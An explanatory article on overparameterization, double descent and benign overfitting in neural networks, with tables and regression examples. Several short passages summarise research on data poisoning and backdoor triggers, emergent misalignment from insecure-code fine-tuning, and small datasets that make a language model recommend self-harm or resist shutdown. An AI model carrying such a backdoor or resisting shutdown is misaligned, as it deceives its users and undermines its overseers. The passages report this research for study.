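# Overparameterization, benign overfitting, and how small datasets change what models do

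## What overparameterization and small-data sensitivity mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes may have a million and a half parameters and only fifty thousand labeled photographs to match. Many different parameter settings can usually match all of those labels while giving different outputs on other photographs. A model with enough parameters to fit its training examples in many ways is overparameterized. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including any that are wrong.

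Neural networks that reproduce mistakes in their training data often carry them into new cases much less than one would expect. Statisticians long considered such exact fitting, called interpolation, a warning sign because real data contain mistakes. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with random wrong answers for 5% of them. Judged by the first digit of each answer, the trained network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and was still almost perfect on new sums.

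Experiments on large language models seem to show the opposite. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 datasets of about 150 prompts and responses each. Training on any one of them makes a small language model more likely to do something outside the data's subject, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers read 64 of these datasets and tried to pick out a behavior that each one induces, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. An automated search found the datasets by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that worked, so the results show that 150 examples can have these effects but are little evidence of how often ordinary datasets of that size do.

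Training on 2,000 false sums barely affects a network's arithmetic, while training on 150 innocuous-looking exchanges can change how a language model responds to being switched off. The contrast comes partly from the examples themselves and partly from the measurements, because people use "sensitivity" for several different quantities.

### Training, fine-tuning and poisoned data

Training loss is the average penalty for the mismatch between a model's outputs and the answers in its training data. Test error is the average error on new examples from the same source. For example, a spam filter that misfiles 3 of every 100 new messages has a test error of 3%. Inputs that the source almost never produces hardly affect this average.

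A large language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. For example, after "The capital of France is", the loss is low if the model gives "Paris" a high probability. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand customer-service conversations.

Much fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA correction of rank 8 is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold only 65,536. But a model with two hundred such matrices still has about 13 million numbers to adjust, which gives it plenty of freedom to fit a dataset of 150 examples.

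A poisoned example is a training example that demonstrates an unwanted behavior, such as a coding answer with a hidden security flaw. Either an attacker or an experimenter may have put it there. Clean data does not contain the behavior. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a model might write secure code except when the prompt includes a certain odd string of characters.

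A disposition is a tendency that shows in a model's answers across many topics, such as honesty or a political leaning. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) distinguishes dispositions from two other things that fine-tuning can install: response conventions, which are surface habits like always answering in German, and task capabilities, which are skills like converting Hungarian spelling into sounds. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is a disposition. So is the broad harmfulness that Betley, Tan and colleagues produced in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it to write insecure code, as described in *Emergent Misalignment*.

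### The random-label experiment

The modern study of interpolation began with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a class chosen at random. Only chance then decided whether a picture was labeled a frog or a truck, so there was no pattern to learn. They trained several ordinary networks on these labels without changing the training settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only modestly longer than on the true labels.

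| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

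Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the results in the right-hand column are at chance level. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million photographs and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also gave a short proof that even a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, as they cropped it, such a network needs about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

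To see why this bothered theorists, it helps to have the classical guarantee in view. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, give it roughly in this form:

error of the trained model ≤ error of the best model in the class + √(capacity ÷ number of training examples)

The "class" is the set of functions the network can compute with some setting of its parameters. Capacity measures how many different labelings of the data that class can fit, and for neural networks it is at least roughly the number of parameters. For the small Inception network, with about 1,650,000 parameters and 50,000 training examples, the last term is √(1,650,000 ÷ 50,000), or about 5.7, ignoring constant factors. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee places no useful limit on the error.

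Theorists knew this before 2016. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective from 2026, describes cautious optimism at the time that someone would find another sense in which trained networks are simple, perhaps in the size of their weights. The random-label results rule out the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class, whatever the parameter count, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If the reachable part were simple, training error and test error would have to stay close together for any labels, and the networks would have failed to fit the random ones. In fact, the gap between training and test accuracy for the small Inception network was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. Because the network and training procedure were the same in both cases,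 a bound that depends only on them has to allow for a 90-point gap, so it can't explain why the gap with true labels was only 14.

The same problem affects uniform stability, an older formal notion of sensitivity that measures how much a training procedure's result can change when one training example is swapped for another. It depends only on the procedure, not on the labels. Explicit regularization, meaning added devices that restrain a network during training, did not explain the networks' good test results either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test photographs with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% without either. These findings are consistent with the classical theorems, which guarantee good performance when the class is simple but give no useful guarantee when it is not. Neural networks turned out to work well in the second case. Later researchers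 found that test error can fall again as models grow past the size at which they can first fit the training data exactly, a pattern called double descent.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels, a part of the experiment that popular accounts tend to leave out. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error climbed steadily as the share of random labels grew. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found the same with a network that tells animals from vehicles, and the harm persisted as they enlarged the training set. They call this tempered overfitting, meaning that wrong labels make the network less accurate but far from useless. The claim that networks absorb wrong labels with little loss is therefore fair when few labels are wrong, as in the addition experiment, but too strong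 as a general rule.

Networks can tolerate much more label noise than these results suggest when random labels are added to the correct ones instead of replacing them. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits using 100 randomly labeled images for each correctly labeled one, and it still reached over 90% test accuracy. They did not show that the network had fitted the wrong labels, so this is evidence of robustness to noise, not of harmless interpolation.

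Rolnick and colleagues' explanation is that random errors push the parameters in conflicting directions and roughly cancel, leaving a small but consistent signal from the correct labels. When they made the errors less random, with 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy held up until the most common false label was almost as frequent as the true one. They state that they assume no adversary. Poisoned examples break that assumption because they all push the parameters in the same direction.

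### Three measures of sensitivity

Suppose someone adds a batch of examples to a model's training data and wants to know how much the model has changed.

One way to measure small-data sensitivity is by the change in average test error. Nearly all the work on interpolation uses this measure, and it is the right one for a question like "will wrong labels spoil my classifier?"

Small-data sensitivity can also mean how much a model's responses change on a particular set of rare or unfamiliar inputs, such as prompts that contain a trigger, or questions about ethics put to a model that has just been trained on code. These inputs often have no correct answer to score, so experimenters count how often a behavior appears in the responses to a fixed list of prompts.

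A model's behavior on a small set of inputs can change completely while its average test error barely changes. If the set makes up a share p of ordinary use, and the error rate on it rises by Δ, the average error rate rises by only p × Δ. For example, if the set is one input in 10,000 and the model goes from always right to always wrong on it, average test error rises by 0.01 percentage points. A test on 10,000 ordinary inputs, for a model that errs 5% of the time, has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the change would be too small to detect. A backdoor is the extreme case, because a test set normally contains none of the triggers that activate it.

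The addition experiment provides both measures for one network. Midway through training, the network answered nearly all the corrupted sums correctly, although it had never seen their true answers. It then switched to the planted wrong answers on those 2,000 sums, while its behavior on new sums barely changed. Du and colleagues found that the network still computed the right answers before producing the wrong ones. At an intermediate layer, they could read off the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that when about 80% of the labels in an arithmetic task are wrong, a network can still recover the true rule internally, but the pressure to fit the wrong labels suppresses it.

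The remaining measure is the number of examples needed to produce a change of a given size. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what size of change counts and how the examples were chosen. Ye and colleagues included a dataset if the behavior became more frequent than the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model and appeared in at least three test responses. That threshold is reasonable for detecting side effects but low for concluding that a model's character has changed. They also found their 150 examples through a search, so that number is closer to the minimum needed than to the typical amount.

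A model can therefore be insensitive when measured by average test error but highly sensitive by the other two measures. This happens if a few hundred poisoned examples install a backdoor in the model and leave its other behavior unchanged.

### Where language models fit their data exactly

The mathematics of interpolation concerns models that fit their training data exactly or nearly so, which large language models mostly do not do in pretraining. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021, since updated), a survey of the theory, does not treat pretraining as a standard case because it often passes over the text only once or a few times and need not bring the loss near zero. Zero loss would require the model to give probability 1 to each next word, and ordinary text is not that predictable. After "She walked into the", a model could be certain of the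 next word only if it had memorized the passage.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on measurements of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while pretraining text runs to terabytes. It could still memorize many individual passages but not the whole dataset, so it would not be overparameterized with respect to its pretraining data.

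In fine-tuning, a model's parameters outnumber its training tokens. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models of 1.1 to 70 billion parameters for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had more than 15,000 parameters per token of fine-tuning text. Training loss fell nearly to zero.

On text outside the training set, that model got worse by one measure and better by another. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, worsened from 13 to 103. But when the model always picked its most probable next word, human judges rated its longer continuations at least as good as the original author's 43% of the time, up from 26% before fine-tuning. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages, so the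 model was not reciting them. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, repeated the procedure on a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 260 passes and found that the fine-tuned model's top choice differed from the original model's at 43% of steps. Fitting a small set of passages almost exactly had changed the model's choices on text it had never trained on.

Most fine-tuning stops well short of this, and when it stops can matter as much as the number of examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow harmful datasets and found that broad misalignment emerged only after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping earlier avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the task performance on average.

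## Double descent: how test error falls again after a perfect fit

Statistics textbooks teach that a model can be too small or too large. A straight line misses a curved trend, and a wiggly curve through every data point fits the errors in the data as well as the trend. Test error plotted against model size therefore forms a U, and the usual advice is to choose a model near the bottom. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the plot past the model size where the U normally ends.

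In their clearest experiment, Belkin and colleagues took 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They computed N random wave-shaped functions of each image's pixels and fitted only the weights on those N features. Test error fell at first, then rose as N approached 10,000, the smallest number of features that could fit every training image exactly. This number is the interpolation threshold, and a model with exactly that many features could not classify new digits. With still more features, test error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named the pattern double descent, although *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to work from 1989 onward.

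They found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. These networks have ten outputs, so an exact fit has to match 40,000 numbers. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

### Deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in larger networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and of a simpler five-layer convolutional network. Most of the ResNets were trained for 4,000 passes over the data, far longer than usual. They also trained transformers of different widths to translate between languages.

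| Task | Network | Wrong labels added | Does test error peak as the network grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No, only a plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer network | None | With one of two training algorithms |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, five-layer network | 5–20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | ResNet18, five-layer network | None | Yes |
| German–English and English–French translation | Six-layer transformer | None | Yes |

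Wrong labels make the peak in test error higher, but the peak can appear without them. Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the data and what the network can easily express, and that random labels are one way to create this mismatch.

The location of the peak depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the number of parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Test error peaks where this number is about equal to the size of the training set. Wrong labels and randomly cropped images make the data harder to fit, and both moved the peak to larger networks. Longer training makes an exact fit easier, so the test error of a single large network could fall, rise and fall again during one training run.

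"Deep Double Descent" proposes that added complexity lowers test error except when effective complexity is close to the number of examples. The paper gives no formal rule for what counts as close, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Early stopping removes most of the peaks, since a network that stops training before it fits its data never reaches the threshold. The exception the paper reports is ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where a peak remained even when training stopped at the point of lowest test error.

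If the threshold depends on the number of examples, collecting more data can push a model into it. A transformer that easily fits 4,000 sentence pairs may barely fit 18,000. For some sizes of transformer, the one trained on 18,000 pairs did worse on new sentences than the one trained on 4,000. The effect was milder for the five-layer network on CIFAR-10, where, over a range of widths, training on four times as many images brought no improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data do harm when they stopped training at the best moment.

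### The curve in linear regression

Linear regression produces the same curve, and there the cause can be worked out exactly. Suppose each example has p features, which are independent random numbers with variance 1. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose squares add up to 1, and each training answer also contains random noise with variance s. There are n examples, and g = p/n is the number of parameters per example. Excess error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction for a new input and the noise-free answer. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give its value when p and n are large:

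excess error = s·g/(1 − g), when g < 1

excess error = (1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1), when g > 1

When g is above 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The second formula applies to the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution if it starts with all weights at zero. Each step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a combination of those inputs, and only one exact fit has that form. A preference that comes from the training procedure in this way, with no explicit rule behind it, is an implicit bias. (Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of zero, and the corresponding solution there is the one that changes them least.)

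With noise variance s = 0.25, the formulas give:

| Parameters per example (g) | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1, so the fitted model is worse than this baseline between g = 0.8 and g = 1.33.

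A case with two examples shows where the peak comes from. Let the true weights be 1 and 1, and let the two inputs be (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct answers are 1 and 1.1, but noise changes the second to 1.3. The only weights that fit both answers exactly are 1 and 3. The inputs differ by only 0.1, in the second coordinate, so the second weight must be large to produce the difference of 0.3 between the answers. An error of 0.2 in one answer therefore becomes an error of 2 in the second weight, which makes the squared error in the weights 4.

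Adding an irrelevant third feature, with value 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, changes the minimum-norm weights to roughly 1, 0.03 and 0.30. The new feature accounts for most of the discrepancy with a small weight, and the squared error in the weights falls to about 1.03. But the second weight should be 1 and is now almost 0, so the model has lost real signal along with the noise. The table shows the same tradeoff on a larger scale. As g rises from 1.1 to 10, the error from fitted noise almost disappears, while the error from missed signal grows to 0.90.

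### How far one more example moves the solution

Near the threshold, each example also has the most influence on the weights. Suppose a model with p weights fits n examples exactly, with n smaller than p, and then has to fit one more. Its answers to the old examples must stay the same, so the weights can move only in directions that the old inputs leave free. Call the length of the new input in those directions L. The minimum-norm weights then move by a distance of

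(difference between the new answer and the model's prediction) ÷ L

For random inputs, L² is about p − n. With 1,000 weights, L is about 30 after 100 examples but only about 1 after 999, so the same surprise moves the weights about 30 times as far in the second case. The surprises are also bigger by then, because the weights contain a lot of amplified noise. The model has to fit the new example, so its answer to that example always changes by the full surprise. When L is small, its answers to other inputs also change a lot.

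Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, uses a similar calculation to explain why extra data can increase test error. With 1,000 features and a noise variance of only 0.01, excess error is about 0.19 after 900 examples, rises to about 1 after 990, and falls to 0.1 after 1,100. The last hundred examples before the threshold add a little signal but leave the model hardly any freedom in how it fits the noise.

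Something similar probably happens in deep networks. If the peak occurs because a network barely large enough to fit the training data has to amplify noise, averaging several networks should shrink the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging helped considerably near the threshold. But *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, notes that a complete theory exists only for simpler models such as linear regression.

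### When the larger model wins

The regression example has a peak and a second descent, but it gives no reason to prefer a large model. Past the threshold, excess error never drops below 0.75, while a model with half a parameter per training example reaches 0.25 and smaller ones do even better. Small models have this advantage partly because every model in the example, however small, is assumed to have all the features that matter.

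Real small models usually lack some of the features that determine the answer. Hastie and colleagues also analyze regressions of this kind. Missing features increase error in two ways, because the model can't predict their contribution and that contribution also acts as extra noise. Suppose the model lacks a share 1/(1 + g) of the signal, so that bigger models miss less, and keep s at 0.25. Below the threshold, excess error is then always above 1, which is worse than predicting zero. Past the threshold, it falls to a minimum of about 0.94 near g = 6, so the best model is overparameterized, but its excess error is only about 6% lower than that of predicting zero.

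The gain is larger when the features overlap. In another of their examples, the answer depends on a few hidden quantities, and every feature is a noisy measurement of them, as when many imprecise thermometers record the temperature of a few rooms. Extra features help average out the measurement errors. For natural choices of the settings, test error keeps falling as the model grows and is lowest for the largest models. Pixels in a photograph overlap in a similar way, which may be why Belkin and colleagues' largest models beat their best small ones. The comparison with neural networks is exact only when training barely changes a network's weights, but most networks learn new features as they train.

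Test loss can fall a second time without returning to its earlier minimum. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 5,000 examples with LoRA corrections of increasing rank. With no correction, the output layer's 19,300 trainable parameters, nearly four per example, fitted only 67% of the training data. Training accuracy reached 99% at rank 24, and test loss peaked at rank 64. With 80 passes over the data instead of 40, the peak moved to rank 32. At the highest ranks, test loss fell again but stayed above the minimum it had reached at small ranks.

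*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It attributes this to early stopping and similar measures, which remove the peak. Pretraining also rarely comes near an exact fit, so these models mostly stay below the threshold. The steady gains from making language models larger are therefore more likely to belong to the first descent than to the second.

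### The dispute over counting parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent comes from plotting error against a parameter count that combines different ways of enlarging a model. Their simplest case is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to sort examples into final groups called leaves. Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more parameters by averaging a growing number of full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves produced either the usual U-shaped error curve or one that fell and leveled off, while adding trees only lowered the error. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier or later.

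A similar change occurs in linear regression. Curth and colleagues show that, past the interpolation threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features, where n is the number of training examples. The model still fits n coefficients however many features it has, and additional features only improve the combinations. They conclude that this change in what extra parameters do causes the second descent, and that it need not happen at the interpolation threshold.

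Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters instead. In all of these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. For example, a model that averages the k most similar training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number is n/k. In the regression example, a model with ten parameters per example has an effective number of only n/9 on new inputs. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

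*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) replies that such measures rule out double descent by construction. The definition supports this, because the error from fitted noise equals the noise variance times the effective number, divided by n. Plotting test error against the effective number is therefore close to plotting it against one of its own components. The paper still finds a second descent for random features, random forests and linear regression when it uses a different measure, based on how similar a model's features make its inputs.

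The same paper accepts part of the criticism for Belkin and colleagues' small neural networks. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above it started from random weights. The second descent begins exactly where the starting weights change, so it may be an artifact of that change. Belkin and colleagues also ran a version with random starting weights throughout, and report that the curve was noisier but still showed double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues used the same random start for all sizes, so this objection does not apply to their deep networks. Curth and colleagues limit their claims to methods other than deep learning. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later extended their measure to neural networks.

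Everyone in this dispute accepts the measured errors. Someone deciding how many features to include controls the raw number, so the double descent curve is the relevant one for that decision. The effective number is more useful for explaining the curve, but it can't be used to tell which model predicts best. In the regression example, the models with g = 0.5 and g = 2 have the same effective number but excess errors of 0.25 and 0.75. Still, Curth and colleagues have a good case that reaching an exact fit isn't itself what makes error fall again.

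The curve also depends on testing the model with new inputs. Older statistical work often asked how well a model would predict fresh answers for the inputs it had already seen, such as a second yield from the same plots of land. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, shows that a second descent is impossible on that test. Every model that interpolates repeats the recorded answer, including its noise, and the fresh answer has separate noise. The average squared error is therefore exactly twice the noise variance, whatever the model's size. Statisticians who used this test could not have seen double descent, even with enormous models.

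### Whether the classical theory is wrong

Double descent is compatible with the classical division of error into a part from missed signal and a part from fitted noise. The table for linear regression uses this division. But double descent contradicts the expectation that the noise part always grows as the model gets larger.

Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly regard the classical guarantees as inapplicable to interpolating models but not refuted. Those guarantees must hold for any data source, so a complex class of models can lack one and still do well on a particular source. No guarantee about the gap between training and test error could help much here either. If even the best possible model errs on 10% of new cases, a model with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it is trained on.

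Sterkenburg and colleagues are more critical of the explanation that has replaced the theory. Belkin and colleagues present the second descent as a case of Occam's razor. They argue that a larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, so training can find a fit that is smoother and has a smaller norm. When they fit ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000, the larger model's curve was smoother and its norm was 159 instead of 695. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to low error without further assumptions about the world.

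The regression formulas support them. The squared weights of the minimum-norm solution add up to about 0.13 at g = 10, compared with 0.75 at g = 2, so the larger model is much simpler by this standard. Yet its excess error is higher, at 0.93 instead of 0.75. In the example with hidden quantities, the same preference for small weights gives the best results in the largest models. Belkin and colleagues prove that a small norm limits the error, but only for noise-free answers that come from a suitably smooth function. A small norm helps when the signal lies mainly in the directions in which the inputs vary most. The spread of that variation also determines how much harm fitted noise does.

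## Benign overfitting: when fitted noise does little harm

A model that fits noisy data exactly stores every error in its weights. The harm depends on how much those errors affect predictions for new inputs. Suppose a model predicts house prices from ten quantities that matter, such as floor area, and 100,000 incidental details that each vary only slightly, such as the exact shade of the front door. If one sale price in the training data is wrong, the model can fit it by putting tiny weights on that house's particular combination of incidental details. Other houses share almost none of that combination, so their predicted prices barely change.

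In this theory, a direction is a weighted combination of the input features, and its variance measures how much inputs differ along it. In the favorable case, the signal lies in a few high-variance directions, and the model fits the noise using a great many low-variance ones.

Suppose inputs have m weak directions, each with variance v, so that the weak part of an input has a squared length of about mv. To store an error e for one training example, the minimum-norm solution adds that example's weak part, multiplied by e/(mv), to the weights. This changes the prediction for that example by e. The prediction for a new input changes by e/(mv) times the overlap between the two weak parts. That overlap is about v√m, because the products of their coordinates mostly cancel, so the prediction changes by about e/√m. With 100,000 weak directions, that is about 0.3% of e.

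If the errors in n training examples are independent, their squared effects add up, so the average squared disturbance at a new input is about n/m times the noise variance. For 1,000 examples, that is about 1% of the noise variance.

### The theorem for linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution behaves this way. Real directions have unequal variances, so they needed a way to count how many weak directions are really available. Let λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on be the variances from highest to lowest, and set aside the k strongest directions. Bartlett and colleagues use two counts of the rest, both called effective ranks:

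r = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) ÷ λₖ₊₁

R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² ÷ (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, r and R both equal the number of directions. Otherwise both are smaller. For example, 100 directions with variance 1 and 10,000 directions with variance 0.01 give r = 200 and R ≈ 396.

The theorem fixes k as the smallest number for which r is at least a certain constant times n, the number of training examples. If k is more than a certain fraction of n, fitted noise adds an error comparable to the noise variance itself. Otherwise, up to constant factors,

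error from fitted noise ≈ noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

The k/n term is the ordinary error from estimating k weights from n noisy answers. The n/R term is the error added by fitting noise in weak directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, so a large effective rank is necessary as well as sufficient.

With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions, and weak directions of equal variance, the formula gives:

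| R (number of weak directions) | k/n | n/R | Error from fitted noise, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Having twice as many weak directions as examples is therefore far from enough, and the last row is probably too optimistic. For weak directions of equal variance, the linear regression formula behind the double descent curve gives about n/(R − n) instead of n/R. With this formula, the values for the three rows are 0.01, 0.25 and 1. The constant factors in the theorem cover this difference, so the simple sum is a good approximation when R is very large but a rough one near the interpolation threshold.

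The model also has to keep the signal, which requires the weak directions to have a small total variance. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compare the minimum-norm solution to ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty on large weights. The weak directions similarly shrink the fitted weights. If a strong direction has variance 1 and the weak directions have total variance T, a model trained on n examples learns about n/(n + T) of the strong direction's true weight. With 1,000 examples, that is 99% if T is 10 but only half if T is 1,000.

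The previous section's regression, which had ten parameters per example, lost most of its signal this way because all its directions had equal variance. Kim and colleagues call such cases harmless but not benign.

Benign overfitting therefore needs many weak directions of similar variance whose total variance is small. If the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, hardly any pattern of variances meets this condition. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances falling as 1/i^a fail for every a, and that adding a logarithmic factor to the denominator can make them work only when a = 1. Many more patterns work when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. One is a signal whose variances fall off quickly, plus a little independent noise in every input coordinate, such as sensor noise in a camera.

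### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues sort training methods into three cases by what happens to test error as the training set grows without limit and the share of noise stays the same. They work out these cases for kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed similarity formula, the kernel. Kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on features derived from the kernel, so those features also have a variance in each direction.

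| Type of overfitting | Test error in the limit | Variance of the i-th direction in kernel regression | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best achievable | 1/(i × (log i)^a), with a above 1 | Some specially designed smoothing methods |
| Tempered | Worse than the best, but better than guessing | 1/i^a, with a above 1 | Copying the answer of the most similar training example |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing, or unbounded when the answers are numbers | 1/i^(log i), or falling faster | Regression exactly at the interpolation threshold |

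In the tempered case, the average squared error on noisy test answers settles at a constant *a* times the noise variance, so it exceeds the noise variance by a factor of (*a* − 1) times that variance. For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, *a* is 1 + 1/*d* when the data have *d* dimensions. The excess is then half the noise variance in two dimensions and a tenth in ten. Mallinar and colleagues derive these results from a nonrigorous approximation from statistical physics, but their simulations match it closely.

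Their conclusion sounds more pessimistic than Bartlett and colleagues' because they hold the task fixed as the data grow, whereas most proofs of benign overfitting let the dimension grow with the number of examples. A fixed task is usually more realistic, since collecting more photographs, for example, does not increase the number of pixels in each one.

Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in the image classifiers described earlier, and even in a small network trained on a task where the correct answer was the same for every input. When some of the training labels were flipped, the network never fully learned to give that answer, however much data it had. In the classification tasks with large training sets, test error rose by roughly the share of labels flipped, so flipping 10% added about ten percentage points.

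Networks came close to benign behavior when training stopped early. On a two-class version of the handwritten-digit task, a network trained for one pass over the data approached zero test error as the dataset grew, while an identical network trained to an exact fit did not. Strictly speaking, the first network had not overfitted, because its training ended before it fit the wrong labels.

These datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether exact fitting is benign on other tasks. It may be benign for the addition network described earlier, but a good result at one training-set size cannot show what value test error would approach as the training set grows indefinitely.

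### What researchers have proved for neural networks

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover deep networks. Extremely wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, but their features violate the theorem's independence assumption. *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and Gretton, 2021) proved a result for two-layer networks, but their first layer stays at its random starting values, so each network is still a linear regression on random features.

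*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) analyzes a network whose first layer is trained. The inputs come from two clusters, one for each class, and a small constant fraction of the labels are wrong. Gradient descent fits every training label, but the error rate on new inputs still comes close to the noise rate, the best possible when the test labels contain random errors too. The proof relies on the inputs having so many dimensions that any two are almost perpendicular. The loss on every example then falls at about the same rate, so the mislabeled examples never dominate training.

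Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, can have a sharp boundary between benign and harmful overfitting. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied images made of two patches, one containing the signal and the other random background. The outcome depends on n × (signal-to-noise ratio)^q, where n is the number of training images and q is a number above 2 that describes the network's activation function. When this quantity is large, the network learns the signal and does well on new images. When it is small, the network memorizes the backgrounds and fails on new images. Training loss is close to zero in both cases. The main theorem assumes no wrong labels, so it concerns memorized irrelevant detail more than memorized mistakes.

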